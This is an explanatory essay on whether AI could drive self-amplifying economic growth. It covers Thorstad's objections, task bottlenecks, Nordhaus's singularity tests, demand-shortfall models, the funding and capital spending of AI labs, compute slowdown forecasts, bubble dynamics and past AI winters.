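In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become many times more intelligent than people. He argues that this requires growth to keep accelerating over several orders of magnitude, and that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. His example is a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite in 18.

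This is a fair demand of anyone who predicts a thousandfold rise in intelligence, but self-amplifying economic growth needs less. In the simplest example, with B = 1, growth passes 30% a year once output has risen 15-fold. Ord adds that a hyperbolic model can be useful even if it describes only part of the path, just as exponential growth describes the early spread of a population that later levels off.

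One of Thorstad's remaining objections is that good ideas become harder to find. He argues that AI researchers would face the same diminishing returns as people, because the problems themselves get harder.

Thorstad is right about this, but the conditions of Davidson, Tadepalli and Cunningham all include diminishing returns. They are met only if the supply of research grows fast enough to offset those returns. Thorstad's main example from computing is the falling productivity of chip research, but hardware research's weight of five comes from the same data.

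He also argues that a single bottleneck can stop the process. If nine tenths of an algorithm's steps become instantaneous and the rest don't change, the algorithm runs only ten times as fast. The best reply is that AI systems keep gaining abilities, so the remaining tenth need not stay fixed. Tadepalli's estimates suggest that AI systems have improved fast enough so far. But those estimates extrapolate from software tasks with clear measures of success, and the last tasks to resist automation may be different.

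Another of his objections is that computer hardware has improved far more than what computers can do with it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, yet few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power brought only steady gains in performance.

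How serious this is depends on what a steady gain is worth. In chess ratings, every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so a rating that rises in a straight line makes the odds grow exponentially. The same may be true of the Epoch index. If each point makes research 9% more productive, steady progress of a few points a year makes research productivity grow exponentially. For the loop to work, the gain in research from each point has to exceed what the next point requires, and it can do so even if intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. People can measure whether it does.

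Thorstad's argument about physical limits bears most directly on stagnation. A new chip factory costs billions of dollars, transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and he thinks the industry is running out of capital to keep chips improving. Software research avoids part of this problem, and higher output from AI would provide more capital. But in the hardware loop, investors must pay for several years of construction before better chips can speed up any research. An economy can therefore satisfy the condition in theory and still fail to start the loop because nobody will finance the first round of construction.

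## Whether better technology would raise output and spending

Anyone who pays for a chip factory is betting that better chips will let firms produce more and that someone will buy the output. Even if AI becomes very good at some tasks, slower tasks may limit the economy's total output. And if the economy does become able to produce much more, its customers may lose their wages at the same time.

### How slow tasks limit the total

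The blog Conversable Economist (2026) quotes Charles Jones's remark that an ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Calculation is only part of most jobs, and the other parts did not speed up with it.

Suppose that an economy does two kinds of work, design and assembly, and needs both for everything it makes. Output is then:

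output = 1 / (0.5 / design + 0.5 / assembly)

If design and assembly both start at 1, output is 1. If AI makes design, which is half the tasks, free and unlimited, the first term disappears and output only doubles, to 1 / 0.5, or 2. Better design software cannot raise it any further. If the designers all retrained and became good at assembly, output would double again, to 4, and stop there.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a general version of this calculation:

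output after / output before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here, s is the share of total costs that AI makes free. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily the economy can use more of one task to make up for less of another. At σ = 0, the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions. The example above has σ = 0.5.

| What becomes free | Output, σ = 0.3 | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 0.75 |
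|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of costs | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third of costs | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half of costs | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% of costs | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3 and treat the second row as roughly what would happen if AI took over all the work people do at a computer. Infinite productivity in a third of the economy would then produce a gain of only 19%. But the formula assumes that displaced workers stay idle. If they could do the remaining tasks as well as the people already doing them, the gain would be nearly 80%.

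Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2019. As machines make some goods cheaper, those goods account for a smaller share of the economy, as food did when farming became more productive. Growth then depends increasingly on the tasks that improve slowly, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. In their model, essential tasks that still need people can restrain growth, but growth can become explosive if AI automates all the work of producing both goods and ideas.

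### Estimates from seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks machines had taken over, and when, to measure how strongly slow tasks have restrained growth in the past. No official record exists, so they had ChatGPT's research tool list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate how automated each one was in each period. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which means the share left to people halved about every 40 years.

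Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines got better at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people got better at theirs. But most of the benefit came from giving machines new tasks. If machines had taken over no further tasks after 1950, total factor productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower, even though the existing machines would have kept improving.

These estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's account of industrial history. If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' advantage would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. That would undermine the forecasts but not the general argument about bottlenecks.

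In the forecasts, automation produces more ideas and ideas produce more automation, so growth speeds up. If machines keep improving at the rate seen across private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2% in 2020, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

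Long-run growth depends on the tasks that are hardest to automate. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. In the slower forecast, growth looks the same in both cases for the next 75 years, so decades of ordinary growth would not show which outcome to expect.

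The forecasts are preliminary and have already changed. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, describes an earlier version in which output was 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. After a talk by Charles Jones, the blog Bayesian Investor (2026) gave 13% growth by 2040 as the fastest scenario. Its author expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. American growth since 2020 has been well below the 4.2% at which the fast forecast begins, so the computer industry's pace had not spread to the whole economy by 2026, though it still could.

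### Automating fast enough

When AI labour becomes plentiful, the tasks it does become cheap and count for less, so bottlenecks can shrink AI's share of each kind of work. Davidson and colleagues' result therefore holds under bottlenecks only if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

The model of complementary tasks gives an idea of how fast that is. Suppose AI and people each do half of all tasks at first and each account for half the value of the work. For AI's share of the value to stay at half as AI labour grows, this must hold:

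tasks done by AI / tasks done by people = (AI labour / human labour)^(1 − σ)

The table uses σ = 0.5 and assumes that people move into whatever tasks remain.

| AI labour | Share of tasks AI must do | Output if it does them | Output if AI stays at half of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 4 times | 67% | 2.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 16 times | 80% | 6.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 100 times | 91% | 30 times | 2 times |
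| 10,000 times | 99% | 2,550 times | 2 times |

Very fast growth is therefore still possible despite bottlenecks, but only if nearly all tasks are automated. With σ = 0.3, a hundredfold rise in AI labour would require AI to do 96% of tasks instead of 91%.

Past automation was far too slow to produce self-amplifying growth. Reducing the share of tasks left to people from 50% to 9% would take about 100 years at the pace Jones and Tonetti estimate for private business, and a little over 40 years at the computer industry's pace. But if algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, AI labour would grow a hundredfold in just over four years, even on the same number of chips.

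Automation might reach that pace in AI research sooner than in the whole economy, which also includes nursing, wiring old buildings and running kindergartens. But research has slow tasks too. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices quickly, while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. The AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP settled a question that people had posed decades earlier. The research loop may depend more on how soon AI can also choose good questions than on how quickly it answers them.

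### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

If computers were becoming able to replace other inputs to production, ordinary economic statistics should show signs of it. The economist William Nordhaus looked for these signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), which uses "singularity" for a point beyond which advances in computing make economic growth accelerate sharply.

The obvious signs are that productivity growth should accelerate, owners of machines should receive a rising share of income, and computers and software should make up a growing share of the capital stock. If digital goods are good substitutes for other things, consumers should also spend a growing share of their money on them as they get cheaper. A less obvious sign is that wage growth should accelerate. Trammell and Korinek explain that if machines are close but imperfect substitutes for people, an enormous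 supply of machines makes each person's work more valuable.

The table sets Nordhaus's main results beside newer American figures. The sources are the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), Jones and Tonetti, and *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) by Jason Furman, an economist who has simulated the effects of the data-centre boom.

| Sign of a singularity | Nordhaus's result | Newer figures |
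|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | No | 2.3% a year since late 2019, against 2.2% since 1947 |
| Wage growth speeds up | No | Hourly pay after inflation rose 0.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, slowly | 33% in 2000, 42% in 2023 |
| Computing's share of capital rises | Yes, slowly | Computing equipment and data centres are about 13% of private investment |
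| Spending shifts towards digital goods | No | Software is about 2% of GDP |

Nordhaus found two signs pointing towards a singularity, but they were changing so slowly that he concluded it was many decades away. The newer figures do not change that conclusion. If capital's share kept rising at its pace since 2000, it would take nearly 150 years to reach 100%.

Labour's share of American business output fell to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Automation could explain the fall, but so could firms charging higher prices. The investment figure also covers only new purchases, which can change much faster than the whole capital stock.

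The tests would detect a gradual approach to explosive growth better than a sudden one. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth accelerates slowly until the last bottlenecks disappear, so most of Nordhaus's signs might stay weak until quite late. His results are good evidence that an explosion had not begun, but much weaker evidence about the 2030s or 2040s.

### If workers can no longer buy

An economy without bottlenecks would still need buyers. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas describes an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts with nets and ladders that belong to ten owners. Each owner eats ten fish and ten coconuts a day and wants no more. When self-operating nets replace the fishers, the fishers move to the coconut groves, and everyone gains from cheaper fish. But when machines pick the coconuts too, the workers earn no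 wages and buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 items a day, but the owners want only 200.

Thomas Gries and Wim Naudé built a similar idea into a growth model in 2020. In their model, AI lowers labour's share of income, and AI's owners don't spend enough to make up for the fall in workers' spending. If AI is a good substitute for labour, growth slows even though the economy could produce more.

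Imas calculates how far sales could fall. Some spending, which he calls baseline consumption, doesn't depend on income. The rest rises with income, and output settles where it equals total spending:

output = baseline spending / (1 − share of extra income spent)

In his example, workers receive 60% of income and spend 90% of any extra, while owners receive 40% and spend 20% of any extra. Together they spend 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62%, of extra income. With baseline spending of 38, output is 38 / 0.38, or 100.

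AI then cuts workers' share of income to 5% and prices by 30%. People now spend only 23.5% of extra income, because nearly all of it goes to owners. Lower prices raise baseline spending, but only to 40, since most people already have enough of what has become cheaper. Output falls to 40 / (1 − 0.235), or about 52.

The result is very sensitive to how much demand rises when prices fall. The table shows how low workers' share of income can go before output drops below 100, with Imas's other numbers unchanged.

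| Baseline spending after AI | Output falls if workers' share is below |
|---|---|
| 40 | 57% |
| 50 | 43% |
| 60 | 29% |
| 70 | 14% |
| 80 | Output never falls |

In the first row, a fall in workers' share from 60% to 56% would shrink the economy. That is hard to reconcile with recent American experience. Consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8% while labour's share of output was at its lowest on record, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). Furman thinks the stock market boom has been supporting demand, which suggests that owners spend more of their gains than the island's owners would.

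The simple version also leaves out investment, which could use the money that owners save, so Imas adds it. Investment is 15% of output before AI, but it would have to exceed 50% afterwards to keep output at 100. Lower interest rates could encourage some of that investment, but rates may not be able to fall far enough, as in a stagnation trap. In that case, output drops to about 37, lower than in the version without investment, because firms with idle machines let their capital shrink.

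### Saving too little instead of too much

Seth Benzell and colleagues find a similar decline through the opposite mechanism in *Robots Are Us*, a model that Imas summarises. Young people save part of their wages for retirement, and these savings pay for the economy's equipment. Programmers write code, which lasts longer as technology improves. At first this makes programmers more valuable. Later, the accumulated code does most of what firms need, so demand for new code falls, and programmers move into personal services, where they push down wages.

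Lower wages reduce savings, which leaves the economy with less equipment. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting level. The capital stock shrinks by 65% and wages fall by 25%, even though the economy has more code than ever. When people save a much larger share of their wages, the decline disappears and later generations end up better off.

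In Imas's model, owners save more than firms want to invest, while in Benzell's, workers save too little to maintain the equipment. Giving workers more money to spend would help in the first case but could worsen the shortage of capital in the second. The decline in Benzell's model is also very slow because each period lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments and pension funds have a long time to respond.

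### Whether owners would keep the economy going

The strongest reply to Imas's island is that owners can buy machines as well as fish. Trammell and Korinek point out that in a fully automated economy, the return on investment depends on how many new machines each machine can build in a year. If ten machines can build five more in a year, after allowing for wear and tear, investors earn 50%. Interest rates would then be far above zero, so the limit on cutting them would not matter.

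In such an economy, most sales could be between firms. A chip maker buys robots, the robot maker buys chips, and both buy power stations. This new equipment counts as investment, and therefore as output, even if workers buy very little. But owners who want nothing more for themselves, now or later, would have no reason to keep building, even for a 50% return. Trammell and Korinek find that owners' choices about saving would stop growth from accelerating only if owners rapidly became less willing to wait for more consumption as they got richer. Both accounts therefore depend on whether very rich people stop wanting more.

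Lighting is Imas's example of a want with a limit. Its price fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, but people did not use 40,000 times as much. A commenter on the essay estimates that use per person rose about 13,000-fold. If that is right, spending per person on light fell by about two thirds, but demand was far from fixed. Imas acknowledges that people keep finding new things to buy, such as air conditioning and video games, and that AI could add more, such as life-extending treatments.

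Governments could also move income back to people who spend it. In Imas's example, if baseline spending rises only to 40, keeping output at 100 would require transfers of about 52% of national income from owners to workers. If it rises to 60, 24% would be enough. Imas prefers a public fund that owns shares in companies and pays dividends to every citizen, as Alaska's oil fund does. People could not sell their stakes, which would stop them from ending up with neither wages nor capital.

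Imas thinks AI will probably not shrink the economy. A contraction would require AI to displace nearly all workers, owners to have almost everything they want, savings to have no use, and governments to do nothing. He considers some of these conditions plausible separately but not all together. Weak sales could still keep growth towards the low end of forecasts under much less extreme conditions.

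Lost demand would follow automation, as would the collapse in profits that Milanovic predicts. Lost demand is therefore more likely to limit growth after advanced AI arrives than to prevent its arrival.

### What AI has added so far

AI can raise GDP through the money companies spend building it or through the work people do with it. Only the effect of that work is evidence that better technology raises output, and so far the effect of the spending is easier to see.

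Furman uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to simulate what would have happened without the boom in American spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. About one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds to production abroad. Furman estimates that the boom raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices.

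PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reports a much larger effect than Furman's 0.6%, which built up over about nine quarters. At 2% annual growth, an economy expands by about 4.5% in that time, so by Furman's figure AI would account for roughly an eighth of growth. Estimates that count AI investment without subtracting imported chips will be much higher. Furman's estimate may be too low, however. He warns in *What If?* that the Federal Reserve's model tends to show small responses, partly because its limitations can make it understate effects.

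AI investment has also replaced some other investment, partly by pushing up interest rates. In the third quarter, spending on computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, while housing investment fell at a 3.3% rate. Construction of business premises, excluding data centres and power, fell 13% over the year after adjusting for costs.

Output per hour in American business outside farming grew 2.4% over the whole year, which is faster than the average for 2007–2019 but close to the average since 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that it grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, but quarterly figures are erratic. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported a first estimate of 3.6% for the same quarter.

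Economists disagree about how much of this improvement is due to AI. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the view that firms are entering a "harvest phase". On this view, productivity follows a J-shaped curve, in which a new technology brings little benefit while firms learn to use it and the gains come later. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far. The staff think the recent improvement probably comes from causes that were at work before generative AI spread.

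Surveys support the more cautious view. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported that it had had no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. Executives who used AI themselves averaged only 1.5 hours a week. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) similarly describe American workers' use as "widespread but shallow". Workers use AI for many kinds of task, but for most of those tasks, fewer than half of workers use it.

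Small effects from shallow use are weak evidence of what deeper use would do. The executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or almost half a percentage point a year. That would be a substantial improvement if growth were otherwise 2%, but it would be far from explosive growth.

Longer forecasts differ mainly over how much work AI will change. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of how much AI will add to annual productivity growth over the next decade, ranging from less than 0.1 percentage points (Daron Acemoglu) to 0.7 points (Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel). *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) projects that AI will make GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075. The boost to growth peaks in the early 2030s, then almost disappears as the economy shifts between industries. Arnon assumes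 that AI can substantially affect 40% of current GDP. If AI could also take over most of the rest, including AI research, the boost to growth would not have to fade.

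## Who pays for AI development, and what a crash would do

AI development costs far more than AI currently earns, so it depends on companies and investors willing to pay in advance. The American companies Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta contribute the most. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that together they spent more than $210 billion on chips, data centres and other long-lasting equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They also raised their spending plans for the whole year.

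| Company | Plan for 2026, in January | Plan for 2026, in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | at least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Some of this money is unrelated to AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, for example, and only $51 billion of the $79 billion it spent in the third quarter went to its cloud business.

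Using a wider count, the market researcher TrendForce forecasts that nine American and Chinese cloud companies' capital spending will reach $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). Goldman Sachs, which counts only AI spending, expects much slower growth, from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, according to estimates cited in Wang and Chen's *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026).

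The four companies have so far paid for most of this with money from their other business, but their spare cash is shrinking. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running the business and buying equipment, fell to $62 billion in the year to September, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than their operations brought in. A company that does this has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares.

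Some of the borrowing is less obvious because it takes the form of leases and purchase commitments. Meta will pay a fifth of the $41 billion cost of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, then lease the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Google has committed to $924 billion of future purchases and another $152 billion of leases and similar obligations that have not yet begun.

The leading AI developers are in very different financial positions. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that convert into its shares. Its operating loss was $693 million, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files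 Its S-1*, puts its third-quarter revenue alone at $16.8 billion. In November Anthropic went public in a share sale of about $81 billion, which the Associated Press called the biggest ever.

OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web. It spent about two dollars for every dollar it took in, and it depends much more than Anthropic on investors' willingness to keep funding it.

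### Research is a small part of the bill

Capital spending is a poor guide to what AI research costs. Companies use the same kinds of chips for research as for answering customers' questions, recommending videos and running other companies' software. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) adds that part of the money goes on leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI used 10–15%.

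OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic reportedly spent about $3 billion in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the third at nearly $10 billion. At that pace, the two companies would spend about $80 billion on computing for the year. That is less than a tenth of worldwide AI capital spending, and part of the $80 billion would pay for serving customers rather than research. The comparison is rough because both companies mostly rent their chips, and rent spreads a chip's cost over several years. Still, research at the leading developers costs far less than the wider construction of AI infrastructure.

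A crash that halved capital spending therefore need not halve research. If other buyers pulled out, a developer with money could cheaply rent the chips they left idle. In early 2026, by contrast, spare chips were hard to find, and the hourly price of renting one had risen by about 30%.

### When spending would meet the size of the economy

Epoch AI puts AI capital spending in 2026 at almost 1% of world output, which is where Cunningham and colleagues began their example of AI investment running out of GDP. With spending doubling every year and the economy growing by 3%, AI's share of output is:

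share after t years = 1% × (2 / 1.03)^t

That comes to 14% in 2030 and more than 100% in 2033. Spending would have to slow long before then, because all investment, including houses and railways, is only about a quarter of world output. The table shows when AI spending would reach various ceilings, after which it could grow no faster than the economy.

| Ceiling, as a share of world output | Spending doubles yearly | Spending grows 60% a year | Spending grows 16% a year |
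|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2028 | 2029 | 2036 |
| 5% | 2029 | 2030 | 2040 |
| 10% | 2030 | 2032 | 2046 |
| 25% | 2031 | 2034 | 2054 |

Doubling matches TrendForce's estimate for 2026, 60% is its forecast for 2027, and 16% is the average rate Goldman Sachs expects up to 2031.

If AI spending doubles every year, raising its ceiling from 5% of world output to 25% would prolong the boom by only two years. If the world economy also grew by 10% a year instead of 3%, spending would reach the 25% ceiling only one year later.

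The leading developers can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that together start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the total.

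Computing power would keep growing even after spending reached its ceiling, because chips get about 30% more cost-effective each year. If spending grew by 3% a year, the computing power it bought would grow by about 34% a year. That is much slower than in 2025, when the world's AI computing power tripled. Computing power would take almost two and a half years to double, compared with less than eight months in 2025.

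### What slower growth in computing power would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out how such a slowdown would affect METR's measure of AI progress, the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In their model, the length depends on the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need computing power. If computing power for training and for experiments grows at the same rate, this gives:

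growth rate of task length = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of computing power

γ measures how strongly task length responds to computing power, λ how much extra experiments add to research, and β how fast better algorithms get harder to find. All three are constants, so if computing power grows half as fast, so does task length.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but share the same training methods. Task length rose steadily with computing power across about four orders of magnitude, though the gains seemed to flatten a little for the largest models. The researchers call this evidence limited, and it doesn't show whether experiments drive better algorithms.

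They then applied the formula to OpenAI's plans from 2025, under which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. AI that can complete a one-month task half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that can do so 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests.

A slowdown delays distant milestones the most. If growth halves two years from now, a milestone that was two years away still arrives on time, but one that was four years away takes six years, and one six years away takes ten.

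The dates are probably outdated, since the developers' spending on computing was still growing three- or fourfold a year in late 2026. The proportional rule is more useful. If computing power grew by 34% a year instead of tripling, its growth rate would fall to about a quarter of its current level. The growth rate of task length would fall by the same proportion, so progress that now takes one year would take almost four.

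The model may overstate the delay because it assumes that computing power, not researchers' labour, limits progress in algorithms. That assumption rules out a self-amplifying loop in software alone. If automated researchers could get much more out of the same chips, a spending ceiling would matter much less.

AI has also improved enormously through an earlier slowdown in the growth of computing power. Before the present boom, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that high costs, scarce chips and the difficulty of coordinating many processors would soon end the growth rate of the 2010s. OpenAI researchers had measured that rate in 2018 as a doubling every 3.4 months, or more than tenfold a year. The largest training runs have since grown four- or fivefold a year, so CSET was right that the pace could not last.

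Other limits could take effect at about the same time as the spending ceiling. Developers have increased computing power partly by training each model for longer, but Epoch AI expects training runs to reach their longest useful length, about nine months, around 2027. Larger projects also take longer to plan and build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to a project, partly because investors want to see what one generation of AI earns before they pay for the next. That would delay a trillion-dollar cluster of chips from about 2030 to about 2035.

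*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) calls 2028–2032 a possible make-or-break period. Until then, AI can grow by taking chips, electricity and skilled staff from other uses. After that there will be little left to take, and a single model might cost $1 trillion or more to train. If growth slows, Wiblin expects development to continue as "a slower grind". *Slowdown After 2028* similarly argues that computing power for training could grow three or four times more slowly after 2027–2029, which would stretch progress over decades. Because these forecasts all extend much the same trends in spending and chips, their agreement is only limited evidence that they are right.

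### How a boom can outlast its own crash

In all of these forecasts, investors slow down gradually, but real investors might panic. In *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (2026), Ricardo Caballero, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presents a model in which investors are too optimistic about AI and share prices eventually fall, but the boom can still leave the economy permanently richer.

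The first part of the model links share prices to investment. Let q be the market value of a company's equipment divided by what the equipment would cost to replace. When q is high, it pays to build more. With the values that Caballero uses for illustration, this gives:

growth rate of capital = 0.4 × ln(q) − 5%

The 5% is the share of capital that wears out each year. At a q of about 1.13, companies build just enough to replace that loss. If optimism pushes q 10% higher, capital grows by 3.8% a year.

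The second part concerns how much equipment the economy can keep once the optimism has gone. Owners will hold on to equipment only if it earns enough to cover wear and interest:

required earnings = 1.13 × (5% + 7% / (1 + 1.13 × K))

K is the amount of capital, in arbitrary units. The last term is the interest rate, and it falls as K rises because richer owners save a larger share of their income and accept a lower return. AI strengthens this effect by moving income from workers to owners.

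Actual earnings per unit of capital would normally fall as capital accumulates. Over a middle range they stay level, because AI equipment does the work that extra workers would otherwise do to keep the other equipment in use. The table compares the two.

| Capital (K) | Earnings per unit | Required earnings | What happens without optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 9.1% | 9.1% | Capital stays at 1.15 |
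| 1.20 | 8.9% | 9.0% | Capital shrinks to 1.15 |
| 1.28 | 8.9% | 8.9% | Threshold |
| 1.40 | 8.9% | 8.7% | Capital grows to 1.53 |
| 1.53 | 8.6% | 8.6% | Capital stays at 1.53 |

An economy whose capital starts at 1.15 stays there if investors price everything correctly, even though it could also sustain 1.53. If optimism keeps q 10% above its normal level, capital passes the threshold of 1.28 in just under three years. If share prices crash after two years, capital has reached only 1.24, and it shrinks back to 1.15 as equipment wears out. If they crash after four years, capital has reached 1.34 and keeps growing to 1.53.

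In this example, the long-run interest rate falls from 3.0% to 2.6%, but the rate rises during the boom because companies want to invest before owners are rich enough to supply the savings. That fits the pressure AI investment put on interest rates in 2026. Wages end up higher, though workers receive a smaller share of output. The owners who invested at the inflated prices bear the losses.

Caballero suggests that the economy may already be moving between the two states in the present boom, but nobody knows how far along it is or whether a threshold exists. The paper's charts use illustrative numbers, not estimates. In that example, investors begin by expecting returns five percentage points too high, and this excess takes 20 years of disappointing returns to halve, though real investors may lose patience much sooner.

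AI equipment also wears out faster than the 5% a year that the model assumes. According to Fitzgerald, about 65% of Google's investment in technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. That implies a rate closer to 17% a year. The model also assumes that everything owners save is invested, so it excludes the shortage of demand that Imas worries about.

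The model is most useful for separating what happens to share prices from what happens to the technology. Wang and Chen similarly see a real technological revolution with bubbles in parts of it, such as highly valued private AI developers and speculative data-centre projects. Many internet companies were greatly overvalued in the late 1990s too, but search engines and online shopping still became central to the economy.

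### Earlier funding collapses in AI

AI research has already been through two "winters", periods when funding and interest fell. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government's science funders that AI had achieved far less than its supporters had promised, and most British universities lost their AI funding. Around the same time, the American military's research agency cut its support for open-ended AI research.

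Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. These proved expensive to maintain and failed in unfamiliar situations. In 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed, because ordinary computers had become just as good and cost less. Companies and governments then cut their AI spending for several years.

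Both AI winters delayed parts of AI research without ending it. In 1989 researchers at Bell Labs showed that a neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI, could learn to read handwritten digits, and by the late 1990s banks were using such networks to read cheques. Disappointment with the technology seems to have done more damage than the state of the economy, since the second winter began during a long American expansion.

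The comparison may be too reassuring, though. During both winters, chip makers kept improving computers for other customers, so AI researchers eventually got far more powerful machines without paying for their development. Spending on AI now funds much of that development. Wang and Chen report that data centres accounted for $75.2 billion of the $81.6 billion that the chip designer Nvidia earned in one quarter of 2026. If AI companies stopped buying, chips might also improve more slowly.

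### What a crash would cut, and what would remain

A crash would mainly reduce the amount of new computing power. The table starts with a world stock of 100, triple the stock a year earlier, as in 2025. It assumes that chips keep getting 30% more cost-effective each year and ignores wear.

| Years after the crash | No crash, stock keeps tripling | Spending stays level | Spending halves |
|---|---|---|---|
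| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 300 | 187 | 143 |
| 2 | 900 | 299 | 200 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 446 | 273 |

Even if spending halved and never recovered, computing power would double in two years. But it would take a little over three years to reach the level a continued boom would have reached in one, and about seven years to reach the level the boom would have reached in two. The delays would be longer if chip makers cut their own research.

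If spending stopped altogether, most existing chips would keep working for several years, and developers could use them to train models and look for better methods. Epoch AI makes the same point about a milder slowdown, and sees no reason to expect progress to hit a "wall".

The developers might be less likely than their data centres to survive a crash. Anthropic has committed to buying about $800 billion of computing, roughly 12 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Its five largest customers supply about a quarter of its revenue. If customers cut back, it could have to pay for more chips than it could use, and the cloud companies that count on its payments would suffer too. A developer short of money might also drop its more speculative research in favour of products that sell immediately.

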